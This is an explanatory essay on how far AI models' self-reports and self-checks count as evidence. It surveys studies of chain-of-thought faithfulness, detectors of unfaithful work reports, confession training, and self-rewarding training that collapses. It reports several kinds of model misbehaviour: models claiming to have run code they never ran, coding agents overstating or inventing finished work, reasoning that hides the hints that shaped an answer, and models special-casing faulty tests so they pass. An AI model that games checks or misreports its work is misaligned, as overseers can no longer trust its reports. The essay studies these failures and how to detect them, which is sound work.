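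The scientific literature had this problem before language models. Xu and colleagues found a reference that gives the wrong title for AugMix, a well-known 2020 paper on image recognition. The same wrong title appears in 16 papers from three conferences, and Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lists 220 citations to it. Sixteen groups of authors are very unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so most probably copied it.

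Models can now invent references that other papers then copy. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles that match no real publication but appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Someone who searches for an invented title may therefore find it listed and conclude that it is real. The audit would also accept an invented title that enough authors had copied, because it accepts any title that Google Scholar shows several papers citing. Models also learn from these papers, so a later model may recall a title that an earlier one invented, and their agreement would not show that the publication exists.

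A search tool can also return an entire article that a model wrote. If that model had the same misconception as the one now answering, the article will contain it too. The cited article then exists, says what the answer claims, and seems to support it, but it adds little more evidence than another sample from the model would.

Tracing a claim to its origin can be difficult. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed a claim about his motives to a Wikipedia page but gave no link. The EBU and BBC researchers found that Wikipedia attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a *Le Monde* article behind a paywall, so they couldn't establish whose view it was. Three names appeared in the chain, but they may all lead back to one person's opinion. To count sources, a reader has to find out where each one got its information. Two newspapers that print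 the same agency report count as one source, while a court record and an interview with a witness count as two. A shared mistake or unusual phrase is a good sign that one source copied the other.

Most of a citation's value as evidence comes from opening the source. An unopened citation has some value if testers have measured how often that system's citations are accurate, but even among the strongest models in *Cited but Not Verified*, at least 23% were inaccurate, and readers can't tell from an average which ones. Opening the source gives them evidence about the particular claim. Failing to find the source can be just as informative, as when Avianca's lawyers exposed *Varghese* by searching for it.

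## Can a model vouch for its own work and reasoning?

In May 2023 an instructor in Texas pasted his students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. He tested each paper twice, and ChatGPT answered yes for every one, according to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023). He told the students they would all get a grade of X, for incomplete. TweakTown's *Professor fails his entire class after ChatGPT told him they all cheated* reported that when Reddit users gave ChatGPT the instructor's own email to the class, the reply began "Yes, I wrote the content you've shared". Despite that headline, Texas A&M University-Commerce stated that no student failed the class or missed graduation because of the episode. The instructor later reversed his position, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national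 attention on social media* (2023).

ChatGPT had no access to what it had written for other users, so the essays' style was its only evidence of who wrote them. It claimed to have written the instructor's email as readily as the essays, so it was probably about as likely to say "yes" to text it hadn't written as to text it had. Testing each paper a second time therefore added nothing.

A model sometimes has information about its work that nobody else has, so it is natural to ask what it did, as we might ask a student whether she wrote her essay. Within one conversation, it can draw on the messages so far, the results of any programs it ran, and traces of its earlier internal computation. But it writes a report about itself the way it writes any other text, one word at a time, and it can produce a plausible report without using any of that information. In the text that models learn from, people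 who write "I ran the tests" have usually run them, so a model can learn to write that sentence where it would normally appear, whether or not it has run anything.

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, in one case on its own laptop, although it had no tool for doing so. When a user asked for a large prime number, the model gave a number that it claimed to have tested in Python, but the number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, the model claimed to have miscopied the number from a terminal window, which didn't exist either. Transluce suggested that one cause was that OpenAI's system discarded the model's written reasoning after each reply. When a user asked how the model had reached its last answer, it could no longer see that reasoning, so it had to guess or admit that it didn't know.

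### Planted hints

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text would be valuable evidence if it revealed what led the model to its answer. To test whether it does, researchers plant an influence on the answer so that they know at least one real influence.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning mentioned hints that had changed their answers. Researchers asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular option, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence that it was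 complete.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were blunter and his standard for an acknowledgement was looser, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model had become more open. Scoring the same responses a different way raised the overall rate to 82.6%. The figures depend heavily on the method, but both studies found that models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer.

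The models were least likely to acknowledge a hint about their own past, a false statement that they had answered the same question in an earlier conversation and chosen a particular option. When this hint changed their answer, they acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key. A user who shows a model its earlier answer for a self-check is giving it the same kind of hint. The model may then defend that answer with arguments about the question and never mention that the earlier answer influenced it.

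A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A word search is a rough measure, and an answer can reasonably be shorter than the reasoning behind it. But a user who asked GPT-OSS-120B to justify its choice would have seen a justification that didn't mention the hint.

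Models that work as agents can be influenced by emails, files and search results as well as by the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's views, for instance before a question about a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The same words appeared in the user's message in some runs and in a tool result in others. When the answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning contained a decision to tailor it. For all 15 models, the reasoning contained such a decision less often when the information came from a tool, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. These decisions also appeared less often in every model's reasoning when it had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as a chain of emails,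 than when it received a summary.

Some of these answers may have matched the user's views by chance, since each question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out questions on which the model took a firm side when it wasn't given the information. They also asked a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to detect tailored answers with and without seeing the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning improved its AUROC by at most 0.02 when the user had supplied the information, and made no detectable difference when a tool had supplied it.

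*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to hint tests in general, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to look again at option B and find a good argument it had missed. That argument may be the real reason for its answer, even though the professor's opinion prompted the search. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a false explanation, but a user still can't tell from the argument alone whether the model would have reached the same answer without the professor's opinion.

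*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found in November 2026 that no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of tests for whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning.

### Signs of privileged access

An explanation that leaves something out can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model might assess a patient for heart disease and explain that his age was decisive. The observer, which is another model, then sees a similar patient who is younger and predicts the first model's answer. It makes this prediction once with the explanation and once without it, and the researchers calculate

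gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 30% of the observer's mistakes (0.09/0.30), so the gain is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible account of heart disease might help the observer, regardless of its source. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. Across all five model families, it fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Models' explanations therefore do seem to contain some information about their own decisions that an outside model's explanations lack, but roughly nine tenths of an explanation's value remained when it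 came from another model with no access to how the decision was made.

Some explanations were worse than none. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers who read the explanation made the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

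Larger models may explain themselves better, but the evidence conflicts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own verdict would change, then tested whether it did. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend among small open models but none among the leading commercial ones, and Young found almost no relationship between size and disclosure.

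The most direct evidence of privileged access comes from experiments in which a researcher sets a model's internal state and then asks about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's activations while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations on a comparison text to get a pattern for the concept of capitals. He added this pattern to the model's activations in a new conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In one example, the model reported one connected with loudness or shouting before it had written anything on the subject, so it couldn't have worked this out from its own words.

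Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the best place and strength for the injection. If a model almost never reports an injected thought when there is none, a correct report is strong evidence of an injection. A denial is weak evidence that nothing was injected. Because the model misses about 80% of real injections, a denial is only about 1.25 times as likely without an injection as with one.

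Lindsey counts a self-report as genuine only if it is grounded, meaning that the report would have been different if the model's internal state had been different. A true statement can fail this test. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because its training taught it to. He also warns that even when a model correctly detects a thought, the details it adds, such as how the thought felt, may be invented.

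Another of his experiments comes close to the question the Texas instructor asked. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently used traces of its earlier computation to judge whether it had meant to write the word. A model can therefore sometimes recognise its own words within a conversation, although a false trace can mislead it. A model could not do this for the Texas essays because it had no traces to consult.

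### Reports of finished work

Coding agents are models that edit files and run commands to complete a programming task, and they usually finish with a report for the person who assigned it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 such reports from real sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. The sessions came from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in private companies.

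Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Only 4% misreported what the agent had done or when, as o3 did with its imaginary laptop, whereas 69% overstated what real work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, but the health check had examined the version from before the fix.

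Stricter definitions of false reporting give lower rates. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent setups small programming jobs, each with a shortcut that would look like a finished solution. In 12 runs each, most setups never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, and the two worst did so twice. An agent that avoids this kind of false report can still exaggerate what its tests have established.

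Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion but none of the 21 that admitted failure or only partial success. These numbers are small, but Luo and colleagues similarly found that terminal agents were nearly always right when they reported an error in their own work.

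### The statement and the log

Suppose an agent tries to fix a billing program that charges tax twice, and reports that all the tests pass. The test system has also run the program and logged whether the bill matches the expected amount. If the agent misunderstood the bug, the program will still charge the wrong amount and the log will show a failure, however confident the agent is. But the same misunderstanding can also lead the agent to believe that the fix works and to report that it does. The agent may have based its report on the log, but the reader can't tell this from the report, which would look the same if the agent had run no tests.

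Even when the log and the agent's statement are both true, only the log comes from a source other than the agent. Someone still has to show that the test system that produced the log works, as with a breathalyser. The log also has to reach the reader without passing through the agent, because a copy in the agent's report depends on the agent as much as the worksheets in *Cooper* depended on Thomas.

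A genuine log can mislead when an agent keeps only part of it. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent ran a program that looks for faults in code, but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". The remaining line recorded that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear when the program has found faults. The agent had filtered out the part of the output that could have contradicted its report.

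A log also covers only the version the system tested. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the program it delivered produced the required output in two trial cases, but it had never run that version.

Comparing reports with records takes time, but another model can do much of it. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that reads the report and the full record of the session. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2% of the faithful ones, so it was roughly 39 times as likely to flag an unfaithful claim as a faithful one. The same model found only 60% of the unfaithful claims without the researchers' list of typical errors. The researchers caution that the people who labelled the claims may have shared some of the detector's errors, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

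### Asking for a confession

A log can be accurate and still leave out how a result was produced. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude models programming tasks whose tests contained a wrong expected answer, so no correct program could pass. The models sometimes passed anyway, by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned that answer. A log of those tests would correctly show that they had all passed.

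Ghosh then asked the models for a final report on what they had changed and why. The models disclosed the trick in all 55 cases where they had used one. Sonnet 5.5, which had produced 47 of the 55 tricks, also served as the judge. Given only the final reports, it flagged all 55 tricks and 5 of 202 honest solutions, a likelihood ratio of about 40. Fixed rules applied to a log outside the agent's control caught only 27 of the 55 tricks. The self-reports were better evidence than the rules here because the model could explain the purpose of a line of code that the rules missed.

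The result depended on asking the models for a report. Before that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had disclosed the trick in none of their 52 cases, mostly because they had written nothing to the user. When they reported, they could still see the whole conversation, unlike o3, and they had no obvious reason to hide anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a model would disclose if it were trying to conceal its work or hadn't noticed its own mistake.

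OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. The model writes this confession after its answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission doesn't lower the reward for the answer, so the model has less to gain by hiding a shortcut.

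In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI found that the model both misbehaved and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. The share of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. If it did so in half of the tests, that share was about 9%, but if it did so in a tenth of them, the share was 44%. A model also can't confess a mistake it hasn't recognised. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it uploaded its work to the right place will honestly report that it did.

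## Does training on self-checks make them better evidence?

OpenAI's confession training rewards a model for reporting honestly, so something has to judge whether the report is honest. Many researchers have tried using the model's own self-check to decide what to reward, which takes fewer resources.

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually comes from comparing the answer with a known correct one. Without an answer key, the score can come from a self-check, such as whether the answer matches the majority of the model's answers, whether the model gave it with high confidence, or whether the model later judged it correct. Training on that score then changes the answers that the self-check is supposed to test.

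### One question with a wrong majority

Take the earlier example of a model that gives the same wrong answer on 60% of its runs and the right answer on 40%. Training on the vote rewards the wrong runs. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If training rewarded one vote until the model stopped changing, the result would be

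odds of the majority answer after = odds before × e^(1/β)

where β measures how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. A single real update goes only part of the way. The formula has the same form as the rule for updating on evidence, but here the multiplier is a training setting and would be the same if the majority were right.

The table shows what happens if each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer and the vote picks the same answer every time.

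| Rounds of training | Runs with the wrong answer | Runs with the right answer | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 63% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 76% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 86% |

If the most common answer is right, the same process makes the model more accurate, but it can still make agreement worse evidence. Suppose the most common answer is right on 60 of 100 questions. Before training, the runs agree strongly on 45 of those 60 and on 10 of the other 40, so strong agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3. If training continues until the model gives only its most common answer to each question, a single run will be right 60% of the time, which is probably an improvement. But the runs will now agree on all 100 questions, so the ratio will be 1.

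He and colleagues produced an extreme version of this by training a small model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer to each was wrong. After 100 steps the majority answers were still wrong on all 32, while agreement kept rising towards 100%. Surprisingly, the model also got better at other mathematics problems.

### Gains from majority votes

That improvement is typical of the early results. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on a test's questions without seeing the answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and training treats the most common answer as correct. Training on the 30 problems of a 2024 AIME competition raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on them from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7%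 on GPQA Diamond, where some other models improved by a few points.

After training, a single answer from the model was right more often than the majority vote of 64 answers had been before training. Zuo and colleagues write that the model "lifts itself up by its own bootstraps". The Supreme Court used the same metaphor in *Glasser* when it said that hearsay must not lift itself by its own bootstraps.

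Part of the explanation is that a wrong vote can still score most answers correctly. Suppose the right answer is 15, and ten runs give 12 twice, 15 once and seven other numbers once each, so the vote picks 12. The two 12s wrongly earn a point each and the 15 wrongly earns nothing, but the seven other answers correctly earn nothing, so seven of the ten scores are correct. On AIME, the votes were right on only 37% of the questions at the start, yet 92% of the scores were correct. But whenever the vote is wrong, every point goes to a wrong answer, which makes the 92% less reassuring.

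Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation of how a model can become more accurate than its own votes. Each update combines the adjustments from hundreds of questions, and a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Adjustments from right votes tend to push the model in a common direction, towards better mathematics, while those from wrong votes push it in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. In one model's first batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

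The cancelling depends on the errors being unrelated, as does the value of a second witness. When Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the true scores at random, the expected direction of the update stayed the same. When they instead reversed 20% by a rule that penalised the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, the update lost most of its useful direction. When they reversed 31% this way, it pointed slightly in the wrong direction. They expect training on votes to fail where many questions share a misconception.

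They also trained the same model twice, once on votes and once on true answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 had risen by 24 points with votes and 26 with true answers. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers started at 74.7% and rose to 84.5% with true answers but only 77.2% with votes, so training on votes mostly made single answers agree with the vote more often.

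Training on votes made the model more accurate but also more overconfident, so agreement between its runs became a more misleading guide to accuracy. At the start, the share of runs that agreed with the majority on the training questions was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were right. By the end, this gap had grown to 15 points in the model trained on votes, while it stayed at 9 or 10 in the model trained on true answers.

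### Collapse

The gains may not last if the training continues. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems, using the majority vote among its own answers in place of the correct ones. Its accuracy on other tests at first rose as fast as it did with correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. Agreement among its answers jumped at the same time. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which received full marks because the runs always agreed.

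Stopping training at the peak avoids the collapse, but agreement can't show when training has reached it. Shafayat and colleagues found the peak by checking the model against the true answers to a held-out 1% of the problems, about 170. Training also stayed stable when they took the votes once from the original model instead of from the model as it changed.

Newer work suggests the problem is general. He et al. tested five rewards based on agreement or confidence, and accuracy eventually fell with almost every setting they tried. The decline took about 1,000 steps with the most stable combination. The type of failure depended on the reward. Rewarding the model for giving its whole response a high probability led to very short responses, because each extra word lowers that probability, while rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition.

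Training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, however, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race between each problem's pull towards its own majority answer and tendencies that all the problems share, such as a slight preference for a particular number. With N problems, each one gets 1/N of the training, so the separate pulls grow more slowly as N increases. A shared tendency gains from every problem, so its growth doesn't depend on N. With enough problems, it takes over before the separate answers have settled. In a small network, removing the shared tendency prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, though the theory predicted poorly which individual runs would collapse.

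Several fixes make the vote stricter. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across rephrased questions, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the majority is strong enough. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such safeguards reduce the bias, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

Another fix is to reward varied answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove in a simplified model that if such a reward treats all answers alike, it can keep the right answer among the samples but can't make it overtake a wrong majority. In their test on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse but lowered the accuracy of single answers.

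Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem either, because it only shows more clearly which answer the model prefers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong preference is generally undetectable without outside help, because a strong majority for a wrong answer looks just like one for a right answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides that help by letting an external tool's result overturn a popular wrong answer.

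### Training the verdict

Rewarding a model's own verdicts can work better than rewarding agreement, at least where checking is easy. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution, judged it, and earned a reward if it approved. Around training step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model had found wrong solutions that passed its own check. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. But the base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, so the method depends on the model already being able to check solutions.

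The strongest favourable results come from training that uses outside information to determine which verdicts earn a reward. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen models answer mathematics problems and judge their own answers. A program compared each answer with a reference answer, and the model earned a reward only if its verdict matched the result. Half the answers in each batch were right, so a model that approved everything would have earned only half the rewards.

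Chen and colleagues tested the trained models by having them judge a different model's solutions. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Model size | Before training | Trained only to answer | Trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained to judge also solved about as many problems as the models trained to answer, and the largest used only about a quarter as many words and symbols, so learning to check seems to help with solving. But the verdicts were still modest evidence. Assuming that half of the solutions were right and that the largest model misjudged right and wrong solutions equally often, its likelihood ratio for a pass (how many times as likely it was to pass a right solution as a wrong one) rose from about 1.8 to 2.3.

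The training also left out some of the cases where self-checks most need to improve. Chen and colleagues discarded every problem on which all the model's answers were wrong, because these were usually too hard to teach it much. But a model with a stable false belief about a problem will also get it wrong every time. The models therefore practised mainly on problems they sometimes got right.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check whole proofs, which have no simple answer to compare. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the checker received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs. But the checker could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while criticizing faults that weren't there. The mathematicians therefore also graded its criticisms, and the researchers used these grades to train another model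 to judge whether the criticisms were sound.

They then trained a model to write proofs, with the checker's score as its reward. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the checker easily found flaws. So they made about a quarter of its reward depend on its self-assessment, which had to match the checker's score and contain sound criticism. The model could now get some reward for reporting a flaw in its proof, but it got the most for writing a correct proof and assessing it as correct.

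In the final tests, the same model wrote and checked the proofs. It wrote many proofs for each problem, criticised and revised them, and stopped early if one passed all 64 of its own checks. Mathematicians marked the best proofs and judged that the model had completely solved 20 of 24 problems from three competitions. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, when the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 checks, and it usually identified the real faults in the proofs that failed.

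These expert marks are much better evidence than the paper's measurements of how much revision improved proofs, because those measurements relied on the trained checker. But four unsolved problems are too few to establish a false acceptance rate. Even if the model had caught the faults in all four, a checker that passes half of all wrong proofs would do the same one time in 16.

The outside information was the reference answers in Chen's study and the mathematicians' grades in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. It can also come from a formal checker. He and colleagues cite AlphaProof, which trained on mathematical problems translated into a formal language. A formal checker doesn't become more lenient as the model learns, though the translations still need checking.

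### Measuring the check again

Rewarding a model's self-checks during training makes a favourable result more likely whether or not the answer is right, so these checks call for caution. Courts similarly discount a statement that matches a witness's testimony if she made it after she had a motive to lie.

Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, and a pass from its self-check has a likelihood ratio of 9. The developer then rewards answers that pass. The model now gets 70 right, but it also learns to write wrong answers that the check accepts. Of the 70 right answers, 68 pass, and so do 20 of the 30 wrong ones. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and only 77% of the answers that pass are right. Someone who still used the old ratio would be about 95% sure that a passing answer was right.

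Training can remove slips that the check catches and leave stable false beliefs that it misses, even if the check becomes no more lenient. Training that never rewards the check can also affect it. Chen's 3-billion-parameter model became worse at judging when it was trained only to answer, even though the rewards were based on true answers.

A false acceptance rate therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested. After further training, a tester has to collect new answers from the new version. The questions must have known answers and must have played no part in training or in deciding when to stop, because the model may now give the same answer every time to questions that did. The test also needs plenty of wrong answers, which become harder to find as models improve. If 10 out of 100 wrong answers pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

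A developer can also keep one check out of the rewards. If scores rise steadily on the rewarded check but not on the other, the model has probably learned to satisfy the rewarded check. This comparison is only useful to the extent that the two checks are independent. For example, after Shafayat's model collapsed, a second vote by the same model would have shown perfect agreement, but comparing its output with a small set of true answers exposed the problem at once.

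### Evidence carried into new cases

Defenders of trained self-checks can reply that training on known answers gives a model outside evidence that it can use later. A radiologist who has compared thousands of scans with biopsy results draws on that experience when she reads a new scan. Her opinion is evidence even before a biopsy because earlier biopsies corrected her mistakes. A verifier trained on reference answers could be useful in the same way on a problem that nobody has solved.

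This reply is right within the limits of the tests. After training on verdicts about their own answers, Chen's models judged another model's solutions to different problems more accurately. The proof checker in *DeepSeekMath-V2* helped produce proofs that mathematicians accepted. Neither verifier had merely memorised which answers were right.

Both studies covered only mathematics, however, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know whether their results hold elsewhere or for larger models. A verifier trained on mathematics probably learns mostly checking skills, such as redoing a calculation or noticing that a proof has skipped a case. Those skills should carry over to an unfamiliar equation. They would be little help in deciding whether a court case exists, because the model either knows that fact or doesn't, and practice on algebra can't teach it.

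Outside evidence can also become scarce within the original subject. In the last two rounds of training for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, models labelled all the new proofs. A proof counted as correct if repeated checks found no fault that other checks confirmed. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, which is good evidence for the proofs the experts examined. But if every check misses the same kind of gap, the faulty proof gets full marks, and the next version of the checker is trained to accept such gaps. Only someone who compares new labels with an outside standard can notice this, so the comparison has to continue as long as training does.
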